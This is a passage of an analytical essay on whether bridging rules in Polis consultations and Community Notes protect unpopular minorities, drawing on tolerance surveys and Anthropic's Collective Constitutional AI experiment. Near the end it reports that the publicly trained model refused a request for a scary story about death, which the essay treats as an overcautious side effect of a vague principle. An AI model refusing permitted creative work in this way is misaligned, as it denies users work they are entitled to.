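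People have defended rules of this kind on behalf of very different minorities. Before the American Civil War, John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, argued for a "concurrent majority," which would require the consent of every major interest affected by a decision. He wanted to protect the interests of the South, including slavery. His scheme would have given a veto to slaveholders but not to enslaved people. The essay *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes the US Bill of Rights, which protects the rights of individuals, from supermajority rules such as the Senate filibuster, which protect the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights. Like the filibuster, a bridging rule protects interests as well as rights, because it gives a veto to any cluster in which enough members withhold their support, whether or not their own rights are at stake.

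By default, X does not show a note that has support from only one camp. This helps the sect when the note is a hostile one on a post defending it, but it also leaves a false rumour about the sect uncorrected when only one camp supports the correction. *Community Notes*, a 2025 study of the programme across languages, warns that bridging may neglect claims that are contentious but verifiably true or false, and that it does nothing about bias by omission, which includes missing corrections of this kind.

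The default also applies more often under bridging than under the earlier rule. Bertani and colleagues applied both rules to Community Notes data and found that bridging settled a smaller share of notes, although that share grew over time. They describe this as trading coverage for broader agreement. The trade helps an unpopular group if most of the unsettled notes would have been attacks, but harms it if most would have been corrections.

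On Polis, a protective statement can be at a disadvantage even before anyone looks at its score, because the software shows some statements more often than others. In the formula that Small and colleagues give, a statement's chance of being shown next is weighted by the square of its overall agreement rate, other things being equal. A statement with 35% agreement therefore gets about a quarter of the weight of one with 70%. Statements with few votes get a temporary boost, which gives new ones a chance to find supporters, but a protective statement that only a small group agrees with soon reaches fewer people.

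### Packages and vague wording

The last row of the table should most worry an admirer of dispersed intolerance, because the two clusters dislike different groups. Cluster A wants to ban the rallies of group X, and cluster B wants to ban those of group Y. If each ban has 75 supporters in the cluster that wants it and 15 in the other, each has 45% support overall and a Polis score of 0.12, and fails under both rules.

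Now someone proposes to ban both groups. In each cluster, 65 of the 75 people who want their own enemy silenced accept a ban on the other group as well. The package has 130 supporters, passes both rules and scores 0.42. If 16 of the 75 in either cluster had refused, the bridging rule would have blocked it. So the package can pass without anyone changing their mind about whom they dislike, as long as a large majority of these people are willing to trade.

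In some populations, little trading would be necessary. Gibson's *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* describes people who would repress both left and right, and they would give up nothing by accepting the second ban.

Madison's argument for a large republic doesn't cover this case very well. In *Federalist 10* he defined a faction as citizens united by "some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of others. The package's supporters have no common impulse, since half want X gone and half want Y gone. The variety of a large society doesn't stop them from forming a majority, because they can back the package for different reasons. The size of the country still makes the package harder to pass, since somebody has to propose it and persuade both sides to accept it.

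The same bargain is harder to keep if the two bans go to separate votes. Members of cluster A could promise to vote for the ban on Y in return for cluster B's votes for the ban on X, then break their promise once they had what they wanted. Legislators can see how their colleagues vote and punish anyone who cheats, but participants in a large, anonymous consultation mostly can't. Putting both bans in one statement removes the need for trust, because they pass or fail together. Polis asks for statements that ideally express a single position, and a strict moderator could reject an obvious package, but it is less clear whether "ban the rallies of extremist groups" contains one position or two.

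That phrase does the same thing by being vague. People in cluster A may read it as a ban on X, while people in cluster B read it as a ban on Y. They agree on the wording but leave the police and the courts to decide what it means, and these may then apply the ban to X, to Y or to a third group that nobody had in mind.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether vague proposals win wider agreement by putting off disputes. They measured vagueness by asking readers what a text permits in particular cases. If 30 readers split evenly on whether a policy permits a given rally, the policy gets the maximum score of 1 for that case. If they split 27 to 3, it scores 0.36. The policy's overall score is the average across cases. To score hundreds of statements, the researchers had language models invent the cases and act as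 the readers.

They then looked at four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. They measured bridging as the lower of the two clusters' agreement rates. Vaguer statements did not reliably score higher in any of the four. In data from British discussion groups for which an AI system had drafted common statements, fewer people strongly agreed with vaguer drafts, and more agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seemed to weaken supporters' agreement without winning over opponents.

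Dong and colleagues suggest that a vague statement may fail to reassure either side about what it would mean in practice. The same is plausible for a vague ban. A member of cluster A who reads "extremist groups" may wonder whether the police will apply the phrase to cluster A's friends. So a vague attack on unnamed enemies will not necessarily bridge.

I would not conclude much more than that from the result. The simulated readers' scores correlated only moderately with human readers' scores (0.48) in a check on 20 university speech policies, and the comparison across statements can't show what vagueness causes. Ride-hailing and household energy are also very different topics from groups that people hate. A skilled campaigner's slogan, written to suggest a different enemy to each side, may do better than the average vague statement. The findings don't apply to a package that names both X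 and Y, because it isn't vague.

### Where each kind of protection applies

Dispersed intolerance hinders a hostile majority wherever a decision depends on many people wanting the same thing, as in a referendum, a parliamentary vote, a consumer boycott or a campaign to have a speaker dismissed. Nobody has to introduce it separately in each setting.

A bridging rule protects a group only in decisions made under that rule. The rule on X doesn't decide whether X suspends an account, whether advertisers object to the account, or whether a legislature bans the group behind it. A camp that loses under the bridging rule can take its proposal elsewhere. The one-sided ban that fails in the consultation, with 90 supporters in one cluster and 15 in the other, would win a later referendum among the same 200 people because 105 of them support it. If the consultation is only advisory, a government that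 answers to majorities may do what those 105 want.

Dispersed intolerance blocks a wide range of proposals, but it can fail to stop local ones. Suppose the 200 people live in four towns of 50, and in each town 40 people want to ban the same group, with a different group targeted in each town. Each ban would have only 40 supporters out of 200 in a national vote, but would pass 40 to 10 in its own town council. Madison expected this of small societies. A bridging rule in the town would help only if the town's own clusters disagreed about the group. Gibson's work on the McCarthy years suggests that dispersed intolerance is also a weak defence against officials who act without majority support.

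### Two defences of bridging

A defender could reply that bridging at least removes one-sided attacks, which majority rule lets through. I think this is right as far as it goes, and the protection is worth having. Some data on real opinions offer support. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared methods for choosing a short list of opinions from American discussions of the right to protest, based on how many participants approved of nothing on the list. On the more controversial questions, choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Scoring each opinion by its lowest approval rate in any political group and choosing the highest scorers consistently did better than choosing by popularity.

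But Hafid and colleagues also found that bridging usually left more people out than methods designed for proportional representation, and they warn that consensus-seeking methods can miss minority views. Their groups ranged from very liberal to very conservative, so the test shows that bridging stops one political camp from filling the list, but not how a small group fares when all the camps dislike it.

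The defence also overlooks that bridging blocks one-sided protections along with one-sided attacks. Whether a group comes out ahead depends on where it starts. For example, ten one-sided proposals about a group might each be able to win a majority. If the group already has most of the rights it needs, perhaps eight of them are restrictive and two protective, so bridging prevents eight losses but also two gains. If the group has few rights to lose, the numbers could easily be reversed. Attackers can also adapt. If cluster A can't ban X alone, it has a reason to look for something cluster B wants and offer it in exchange for support.

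The other defence is that opponents who disagree about most things will rarely agree on whom to attack. Surveys could measure how often they do. But even if shared targets are rare, a bridging rule can make attacks on them a larger share of what is accepted, because it selects statements that both sides support. If participants submit 200 statements, two of which attack a shared target, and only 20 statements reach 60% in both clusters, including both attacks, then attacks rise from 1% of submissions to 10% of accepted statements. And even if few groups are shared targets, a group that both sides dislike faces the problem whenever a statement mentions it.

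A ban also has to pass only once. Suppose that both clusters turn against a group during a war and ban its rallies, with 70 supporters in each cluster. Ten years later the fear has faded in cluster A, where 80 people want to lift the ban, but only 35 in cluster B agree. Majority rule would lift it with 57.5% of the vote. The bridging rule would keep it, because the ban is now the default and too few people in cluster B want to lift it.

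## What surveys show about whether dislikes are scattered or shared

Surveys of political tolerance give some idea of how often a ban on one group could win 60% support in every cluster. The researchers recorded which groups people disliked and what rights they would deny those groups. A few also broke the answers down by party, though none asked about bridging.

### From one enemy to several

In 1954 Stouffer asked whether a communist, a socialist or an atheist should be free to give a speech in the community, teach at a college or have a book in the local library. Substantial majorities would not grant these groups full civil liberties, and Stouffer thought a sense of threat was one of the more important reasons, as Stevens (2018) recounts in *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3*.

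He asked about only three groups, all of which researchers usually place on the left, so a respondent who would also have silenced fascists had no chance to say so. The survey therefore shows that hostility to Communists was very widespread, but not that Communists were the only people Americans wanted to silence.

Sniderman points to another of Stouffer's findings, that support for civil liberties was high in the abstract but mostly disappeared in actual controversies. "Everyone should be free to speak" and "Communists should not hold rallies" could each win 60% of both clusters, with many of the same people agreeing to both. A bridging rule would then present both statements as common ground, even though they conflict.

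In the late 1970s, Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus surveyed a national sample and further samples from Minneapolis and St Paul, letting respondents choose which disliked group they were asked about. Sniderman reports that liberals mostly picked groups on the right and conservatives picked groups on the left, and that both were reluctant to let those groups exercise their rights. In a passage of their 1982 book quoted by Stevens, the researchers concluded that age, religion, race, class and education did more to explain which group a person picked, while political and psychological traits, such as a sense of threat and dogmatism, did more to explain how tolerant the person was. On this account, intolerance is scattered largely because people in different social positions dislike different groups.

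### Three ways to count the same dislikes

Gibson (2008), in *Civil Liberties, Human Rights, and Terrorism*, reports a 2005 national survey of about 1,000 Americans. Respondents rated a list of groups from 1 to 11, added any other group they disliked a great deal, and then named the three they disliked most.

| Group | Most disliked (%) | Among three most disliked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ku Klux Klan | 43.7 | 71.3 |
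| Nazis | 12.3 | 63.1 |
| Radical Muslims | 12.9 | 37.4 |
| Atheists | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| Militarists | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| Communists | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Gay rights activists | 3.6 | 15.5 |
| Proponents of abortion | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| Opponents of abortion | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Christian fundamentalists | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Dislike looks scattered when surveys count only the group each person dislikes most, because no group attracts a majority. But when they count each person's three most disliked groups, a majority names the Klan and a majority names the Nazis. Gibson still leaned towards calling the pattern dispersed, because neither group mattered much in American politics by then and people agreed very little about which other groups they disliked.

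In the ratings, about 80% of respondents disliked atheists to some degree, 79% disliked Radical Muslims and 73% disliked Communists, although few people ranked atheists or Communists among their worst three. Gibson also counted how many other groups each person disliked as strongly as one of the three they had named. Only 15% had none, the median person had three, and 23% had at least five.

The ratings are better for predicting votes on bans than a count of the groups people dislike most. Someone who hates the Klan most can also vote to ban Communists and atheists, so counting only each person's most disliked group makes hostility look more scattered than it would be if every ban came to a vote.

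### Dislike is not yet a ban

Many people dislike a group but would not restrict its rights. Gibson asked respondents how they would react if local authorities banned a public demonstration by a particular group. Stevens reports that 46.9% would support a ban on a demonstration by atheists, and that majorities would support one for Radical Muslims and for US Communists. Since about 80% disliked atheists, at least a third of the sample disliked them but did not support the ban. The wording made it harder to give a tolerant answer, because doing so meant opposing a decision the authorities had already made.

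Respondents were harsher towards the groups they had chosen themselves. For their most disliked group, 58% would not allow a speech, 60% would not allow a demonstration and 62% would not let a member run for office. These figures don't measure support for restricting any one group, because respondents had different groups in mind.

The surveys allow a rough estimate of support for banning a demonstration by the Klan, the most widely disliked group on the list. Respondents refused a demonstration to the group they disliked most 59.7% of the time, and to another group they highly disliked 57.4% of the time. If those who ranked the Klan among their worst three refused it at about the same rate, about 42% of the whole sample would support a ban on that basis alone. To reach a majority, roughly three in ten of the remaining respondents would have to join them, which is quite plausible. To reach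 60%, more than six in ten would have to, which is higher than the 59.7% rate for people's most disliked group.

On this estimate, a bridging rule with a 60% threshold would probably have blocked a ban on Klan demonstrations, while majority rule might well have passed it. The Klan's violent history could push refusals above the average, and a 50% threshold would make the result much closer. But in 1954, a ban on speeches by Communists would have cleared 60% in both clusters if the 68% who would not have let a Communist speak were spread fairly evenly. By 2005 that figure was 54%, according to Good Authority, which is too low for a ban to reach 60% in both clusters.

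Psychologists have found that disliking a group and wanting to restrict it are linked to partly different attitudes. Crawford, Mallinas and Furman (2015), in *The Balanced Ideological Antipathy Model*, measured both responses to left-wing and right-wing political activist groups in two studies with 585 participants. People who deferred more to authority were more willing to deny rights to every type of group tested, but they did not dislike the groups more. People more attached to traditional values showed more dislike of groups that threatened tradition and more willingness to deny them rights, but less of both towards groups that defended it.

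Earlier work they cite found that dislike of activist groups came mainly from abstract threats to values, but the wish to restrict them came more from tangible threats, such as threats to safety. If that holds generally, a proposal that describes a disliked group as dangerous could win over people who would otherwise have left the group alone.

### Would people who silence the left also silence the right?

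Gibson's answer in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* is that they would, which undermines the idea that dispersion provides safety. He also found other problems with the least-liked method and questioned the assumption that ordinary people's intolerance becomes policy in the way the theory requires.

In the example from the beginning, 80 of the 100 citizens are intolerant, and their choices of least-liked group are split evenly among eight groups. If all 80 were willing to ban any of the eight, every ban would pass by 80 votes to 20. But a researcher who asked citizens only for their least-liked group would still get different answers, and would wrongly conclude that the groups were safe.

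The 2005 survey partly supports Gibson. People were nearly as harsh towards another group they strongly disliked, usually their third choice, as towards the one they disliked most. The share who would refuse to allow a demonstration fell only from 60% to 57%, and the share who would refuse to allow a speech fell from 58% to 51%. About 45% of respondents would not let the other group do any of the three things Gibson asked about.

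A defender of the theory can answer that a link between two kinds of intolerance is weak evidence of how common they are. If 30 people in 100 would ban everybody and 70 would ban nobody, support for repressing the left perfectly predicts support for repressing the right, yet no ban would win a majority. A ban's success depends on how many people support it, and in 2005 around half seem to have supported bans on Communists and atheists. That is close enough to a majority to worry these groups under an ordinary vote, but well short of 60% in each cluster.

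Crawford and colleagues' results suggest instead that intolerance is only partly general. Deferential people may be ready to restrict anyone, but people attached to tradition oppose some groups and favour others. A traditionalist who would ban one side's rallies has a reason to defend the other's. Dispersed dislikes would then still give some protection, though less than a count of people's most disliked groups suggests.

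Accepting a ban is also different from seeking one. The 70 citizens with other enemies might say yes to an interviewer but never sign a petition, attend a meeting or mention the matter to a legislator. Much of the safety in dispersed intolerance could come from this inertia. A Polis consultation removes much of this inertia, because one hostile participant can write the statement and the software then shows it to people who would never have raised the subject, much as an interviewer does. Gibson's finding may therefore be more worrying for bridging consultations than for the everyday politics he was writing about, at least where the threshold is low.

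### Whose intolerance became law in the McCarthy years

Whether the public's dislikes are scattered may matter less if officials pass repressive laws without much regard to public opinion. In a 1988 study, Gibson blamed elites for the repressive state laws of the McCarthy era. He took his measures of public and elite tolerance from Stouffer's survey, in which the elites were local leaders such as school board presidents, American Legion commanders, heads of bar associations and union leaders. He had data on public opinion for 36 states and on elite opinion for 26.

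*Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, a critical review of this kind of analysis, reports his main coefficients as −0.35 for elite tolerance and only −0.06 for public tolerance. Among states with equally tolerant publics, a state whose elites were one standard deviation more tolerant had laws about a third of a standard deviation less repressive.

The review accepts that the question is interesting but rejects the evidence as too weak to answer it, and its objections are serious enough to leave the public's role open. The difference between the elite and public coefficients is not statistically significant, so the public may have mattered as much as the elites. Gibson also scored laws from 1945 to 1965, while Stouffer measured opinion only once, in 1954, when the McCarthy era was ending. Laws passed before the survey could have shaped the opinions that were supposed to explain them.

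What politicians believed about public opinion may also have mattered. According to Lenz and Berinsky's *Red Scare* (2014), politicians stood by during McCarthy's campaign partly because they thought the public supported him. A published consultation result could encourage such a belief. A legislator who reads that people on both sides agree on banning a group has an excuse to support the ban, even if the consultation was only advisory.

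### Which groups both parties dislike

Chong, Citrin and Levy (2022), in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States*, used the General Social Survey to track tolerance of several kinds of speaker from 1976 to 2018. For each kind, they averaged answers about whether the speaker should be allowed to give a speech, teach at a college and have a book in a public library, on a scale from 0 (fully intolerant) to 1 (fully tolerant). Until about 1990, tolerance of racists, advocates of military rule and leftists (communists and atheists) rose together. Then tolerance of racists stopped rising, and by the early 2000s it had begun to fall, while tolerance of the other groups kept rising. By 2018, tolerance of racists was 0.17 lower than tolerance of advocates of military rule and 0.20 lower than tolerance of leftists.

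NORC, the research organisation that runs the survey, had anticipated part of this. From the 1970s to 2010, tolerance of Communists grew by 0.48 points a year and tolerance of homosexuals by 0.76, but tolerance of racists grew by only 0.09.

Liberals used to be the cluster most likely to block a ban on racist speakers. In generations born before the Baby Boom, liberals were more tolerant than conservatives of all three kinds of speaker, including racists. Younger liberals have become much less tolerant of racist speech, and by 2018 liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly on it. Chong and colleagues connect the change to arguments that hate speech harms equality. People who supported racial equality were once more likely than others to let racists speak, but among younger generations they are less likely to.

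Most of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones, since each generation changed little over time. A shared target can therefore develop slowly, without a war or a demagogue, and people may not notice when its last defenders are gone.

Mutz has more direct evidence on the two parties. In October 2022 she showed 4,124 Americans nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning groups and asked which they liked least. She counted the Klan, white supremacists and racists as a single category.

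| Least-liked group (%) | Racist | Other right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 65 | 27 | 8 |
| Independents | 51 | 23 | 26 |
| Republicans | 30 | 11 | 59 |
| All respondents | 50 | 22 | 28 |

Racist groups were the most common choice among respondents of every party identification, including Republicans. Mutz checked whether Republicans might have been thinking of prejudice against white people, and found that this could be true of fewer than 1% of them. Still, most Republicans chose a left-leaning group, and hardly any Democrats did. Democrats' choices were also more concentrated. On Mutz's measure of dispersion, they were equivalent to an even spread over about four groups, compared with about six for independents and eight for Republicans.

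Intolerance in the United States is focused on the same groups within one party and more scattered within the other, and the two parties mostly target groups on opposite sides of the political spectrum. A ban on some left-leaning group might find support among Republicans but would probably fail among Democrats. Bans on right-leaning groups that are not racist might find support among Democrats but should mostly fail among Republicans.

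Even racist groups might have a cluster of people who would protect them. In Mutz's data, Republicans who chose a racist group as the one they disliked most were more willing than independents to let it speak, and Democrats who did so were less willing. A party's members can dislike a group more than any other, yet enough of them may tolerate its rallies to protect it from a ban. But Mutz asked people only about the group they chose, so her figures can't show how many Republicans overall would support a ban.

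Mutz is gloomier about leaders, and here she sees scattered intolerance as the problem rather than a safeguard. With Democrats intolerant of the right and Republicans intolerant of the left, neither party has an interest in defending free expression for everyone, and the public sees few prominent politicians who do.

A 2017 survey by the free-speech group FIRE and the pollster YouGov covered a narrower population, 1,250 American undergraduates, but more targets. From a list of 64 kinds of speaker, students picked those they might want their university to disinvite. Stevens compared the six kinds that very liberal students picked most often with the six that very conservative students picked most often. Racists, sexists and Holocaust deniers appeared on both lists.

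Stevens then set those three aside and looked at speakers whom mainly one side rejected. Those rejected by the left included speakers whom students would regard as homophobic, transphobic or Islamophobic. On average, 55% of very liberal students would consider disinviting each of the six speakers on their list, compared with 21% of very conservative students for the six on theirs. Far fewer might disinvite an ordinary opponent, with 18% of very liberal students saying so of a conservative Republican and 8% of very conservative students of a liberal Democrat. Ticking a box about what one "may want" takes little effort, so students' actual desire to cancel speakers was probably weaker.

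### Extremists and vulnerable minorities

Nazis, Klansmen and Holocaust deniers top these lists, but unpopular religious minorities also appear on them. Many readers will not mind if a bridging rule fails to protect the first group, and some would count that as a success, but the rule treats both groups alike.

University of Minnesota sociologists found that 45.5% of Americans disapproved of Muslims, up from just over 26% ten years earlier, Religion News Service reported. About 40% said that atheists did not share their vision of America at all. Both figures are below half, so by this measure neither group could be disliked by most members of every cluster. Yet Gibson found that about 80% of Americans disliked atheists, whom his survey described as people against all religion and churches. The difference in wording may explain much of the gap. Wording also gives whoever writes a proposal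 some power, because an attack on "Radical Muslims" or on people "against all religion" could draw support that an attack on Muslims or atheists would not.

The clearest recent example of focused intolerance comes from Western Europe. Sniderman describes experiments in several liberal democracies that are among the most rights-minded countries in the world. Large majorities in these experiments, often 75% or more, declined to support Muslims' rights to freedom of religion, speech and assembly in particular cases, such as renting a meeting room in a public library.

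Sniderman does not think prejudice alone can explain majorities this large. People who can't stand Muslims oppose the meeting whatever its topic, but they are a minority. The one-sided majority appears when the meeting is about conservative religious teaching on the rights and responsibilities of women. Liberals who would normally defend a Muslim meeting then object too, because they think a preacher is urging people to live by rules that conflict with equality.

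Here one group refuses out of hostility to Muslims, and another refuses the same thing out of a commitment to women's rights. A bridging rule would count this as agreement between people who usually disagree, as it was designed to do. Sniderman's summary does not divide the results by party or ideology, so we can't tell from it whether such a refusal would pass. But if 75% of people support the refusal and the two clusters are equal in size, support can be below 60% in one cluster only if it is above 90% in the other.

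The same research offers some hope for the target group, because ordinary value conflicts reduced but did not eliminate support for Muslims' right to hold a public event. A protective proposal about meeting rooms in general might therefore pass in both clusters, although one about a particular preacher would fail.

### Safe from a ban and still afraid to speak

Dispersed intolerance and bridging can stop a ban, but people also keep quiet because of what their neighbours think. In 1954, at the height of the Red Scare, Stouffer asked people whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to, and 85% said yes. Gibson compared those answers with answers from 2005, when only 76% said yes.

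Gibson suggests that focused intolerance in the 1950s burdened a small political minority and left most people unaffected, whereas scattered intolerance causes a little trouble for almost everyone. In his *The Political Consequences of Intolerance*, based on another national survey, people who did not feel free to express themselves were also more likely to be intolerant of others. He argues that public intolerance therefore matters even if it has no strong effect on policy.

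The comparison with 1954 is less reliable than it looks, because the question asks people to compare the present with their own past. Someone who had never felt free could truthfully answer that they felt as free as ever. Separate questions from 2005 avoid this problem. About 40% of Americans thought the government would not allow them to organise a public meeting against it, including half of Black respondents and 39% of white ones. Bridging rules on platforms or in consultations would do little about such fears.

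### From a survey answer to a vote

None of these surveys asked people to vote on a specific proposal under a bridging rule, and people's answers about rights in general may poorly predict how they would vote. A question such as "Should this group be allowed to hold a rally?" doesn't specify who would enforce a ban, how long it would last or what the penalty would be. A participant might support a ban in principle but reject every draft of it, or refuse an outright ban but accept a mild restriction.

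The usual breakdown by party may also not match the clusters in a consultation. If the clusters split over car taxes, as in the scooter example, each could contain similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Republicans' greater willingness to let racist groups speak would then be diluted in both clusters, and possibly neither would oppose a ban.

People's targets also change over time. Mutz followed 2,233 people through four surveys between February 2020 and October 2022, and 56% of them changed their least-liked group at least once, even with all racist groups counted as one. But 71% always chose a group from the same side of the political spectrum. A consultation could therefore find a shared target that one held a year later would not.

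Surveys also get an answer from nearly everyone. In 2005, only 7% to 11% of Gibson's respondents were uncertain about the rights of their most disliked group. Polis participants can pass instead, so a ban that half the public would support when pressed might get less support there. It might also get more, if the people who vote are the ones who care most about the group. Testing this would require a real consultation in which someone submits the ban and both clusters vote on it.

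## Experiments that gather public input for AI systems

AI companies have run consultations in which people voted on how a chatbot should behave. The results became instructions for training a model or suggestions for revising its rules. A statement hostile to or protective of a group could therefore have changed how the model treated that group's members.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

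The experiment that used bridging most directly took place in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for the models' answers. Its employees had written the list. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company wanted to try a list that reflected the preferences of people who didn't work there, so it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to collect those preferences on Polis.

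*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gathered input from 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the recruiting firm could not track. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without that background had submitted a lot of nonsense in pilot runs.

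The researchers started the consultation with 21 statements of their own. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements. Polis found two opinion clusters, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers cleaned the data.

The clusters reflected opinions about chatbots, and the researchers chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy. The published analysis therefore doesn't show whether Muslims, atheists or any other unpopular group leaned towards one cluster. A group that made up 1% of the sample would have had about ten members. Since each participant voted on roughly one in eight statements, only one or two of the ten would have voted on any given statement. The group could not have formed one of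 the two clusters, and its votes would hardly have changed either cluster's average.

### How high the bar was

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus score, which multiplies together the estimated agreement in each cluster. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they worried that a list of a very different length might disrupt the training. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723.

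This cutoff is demanding with two clusters. Agreement within a cluster cannot exceed 100%, so a statement needed at least 72% agreement in each cluster to pass, and one equally popular in both needed 85% in each. The ban on a shared target in the earlier example, with 70% support in each cluster, scored just under 0.5 and would have fallen well short.

But the cutoff was high only because participants agreed so much. The average score was 0.64, which corresponds to about 80% agreement in each cluster. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. In a more divided consultation, the same method would have had to accept lower scores to find 95 ideas. If the last of them had scored 0.45, the ban would have entered the constitution.

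*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", since principles that most participants chose would govern the model. This misdescribes the formula, because the smaller cluster could keep any statement out if a little over a quarter of its members withheld agreement. But the objection is fair for a group too small to form a cluster. Its members faced a very large majority in each cluster instead of an ordinary majority overall, and could not block a statement either way.

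### Equal treatment and special priority

Several statements about minorities and discrimination met the threshold for inclusion. Other statements on these subjects that the researchers had supplied at the start do not appear in the final list of 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the full list beside the company's own 58 principles.

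| What the AI should do | In the public constitution? |
|---|---|
| Be accessible to and understanding of people with disabilities | yes |
| Encourage acceptance of people of all races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds | yes |
| Avoid racism, sexism and discrimination by race or sexual preference | yes |
| Respect rights to freedom, equality and protection from discrimination | yes |
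| Avoid encouraging hatred or bigotry | yes |
| Put the needs of marginalised communities first | no |
| Correct historical injustices and systemic biases | no |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | no |
| Protect free speech, even where content may be harmful or offensive | no |

Protective proposals can win under a bridging rule, but most of the successful ones would treat everybody the same. The proposals to put marginalised communities first and to correct historical injustices, which would do something extra for particular groups, did not make the list. The disability principle is an exception because it requires the model to adapt to a named group. But people with disabilities were not among the groups that respondents in the tolerance surveys wanted to silence.

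A proposal's omission does not show that the clusters disagreed about it. Huang and colleagues give no individual scores for the omitted proposals, and a statement with 80% support in each cluster would have scored 0.64 and missed the cutoff. The proposal to prioritise marginalised communities may have been left out because one cluster objected, because both were lukewarm, or because both liked it but liked 95 others more. Huang and colleagues attribute only two named omissions to disagreement between the clusters, a proposal to put the common good above individual rights and one to put individual liberty above collective welfare.

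The researchers had marked eight of their 21 opening statements as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has even a rough counterpart among the 75 principles. A few of the others may have had majority support but too little in one cluster, like the protective proposal in the theoretical example, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

The missing free-speech statement matters most for tolerance in the political scientists' sense, because it would have required the AI to put up with content that people find offensive. The company's constitution includes a principle on freedom of thought, conscience, opinion, expression, assembly and religion. The public one mentions freedom and equality, but never speech or assembly, the rights covered in tolerance surveys. It also omits four of the company's principles against offending people from non-Western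 or poorer societies.

So for some unpopular groups, a list written by a few employees offered more specific protection than one that needed approval from both clusters. This could partly reflect what participants happened to propose, since people could vote only on statements that someone had written. But the free-speech and non-Western statements were available from the beginning.

Stouffer found in 1954 that Americans supported civil liberties in general but abandoned them in particular cases. The public constitution contains only general principles. Participants endorsed acceptance of people of different religions, but they were not asked whether a chatbot should help a disliked sect write a leaflet.

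### Hostile proposals and the moderators

The moderators' rules excluded hateful and offensive statements, so few hostile proposals can have reached the ranking. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria agreed with Anthropic beforehand, and removed 852 of the 1,127 submissions. Most of those may well have been duplicates or nonsense, but the researchers don't report how many were hateful.

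Anthropic reports that moderators removed a participant's proposal that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record" and set up to limit illegal uses. Many people on both sides might distrust that group, so the proposal is the nearest thing in the experiment to an attack on a shared target. Anthropic lists the removal among the moderators' subjective judgement calls. The moderators were also excluding statements about product features, so they may have removed this one for that reason and not to protect anybody.

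Either way, the proposal never received a score that counted. If it had stayed in and 85% of each cluster had agreed, the product of the two rates would have been 0.7225, just under the cutoff. One more percentage point in either cluster would have put it in the constitution.

Participants voted on a statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. It failed because too few people agreed with it overall, so it would also have failed under majority rule. The statement opposed a set of policies and named no group, so its failure provides little evidence about how an unpopular group would fare.

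Some of the principles that passed are vague enough to be turned against an unpopular group. Under the public constitution, the model should prefer responses that least promote "extreme beliefs", and another principle adds "harmful ideologies". Each participant could decide privately whose beliefs are extreme. Police and courts would settle the meaning of a ban on "extremist groups", but the meaning of these principles depends on how the model applies them in each answer.

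### From the principles to the model

Huang and colleagues rewrote the winning statements as instructions for comparing two responses, so "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. They also merged overlapping statements, so one principle covers racism, sexism and discrimination based on sexual preference. These packages contain only statements that had already passed separately, so merging could not help a weak proposal pass in the way that a joint ban on two groups can.

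The training method, Constitutional AI, uses one model to supervise another. The system produces two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Many such choices train a preference model, which then rewards the chatbot for answers of that kind. The researchers trained one chatbot on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept the training data, number of steps and random seed the same, so any difference in behaviour should come from the principles.

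They tested both models for stereotypes with the Bias Benchmark for QA, which uses questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, followed by a question about which of them is forgetful. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype, because the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

The public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine social categories tested. It also showed less bias than Claude Instant 1.2, a chatbot Anthropic had already released, in six of the nine. The improvement over the standard model was largest for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain the disability result. Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

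The two models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. Human raters judged the standard model slightly more harmless, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

The lower bias shows that consulting the public doesn't have to make a model more prejudiced, which was a reasonable fear. It doesn't show that bridging reduced the bias, because the public's list and the company's list differed in who wrote them, what they covered and how the statements were chosen. To isolate the effect of bridging, the researchers would have had to train a third model on the statements with the most total support. Because the clusters agreed so much, that list might have been nearly the same as the public one.

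How closely the model follows any particular principle is also uncertain. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that this had yet to be investigated for such models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this too, and offer individual conversations as early evidence. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model declined. They attribute the refusal to a principle that the model should choose the least scary response.

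People who agreed that an AI should not be scary were not necessarily voting against ghost stories. A principle against "extreme beliefs" could have a similar side effect if, for example, it led the model to refuse to explain a small sect's teachings sympathetically. The researchers did not test this, and a single refusal is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. But it does show how a harmless-sounding phrase that both clusters support can restrict something few of their members had in mind.

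### A machine that drafts agreement

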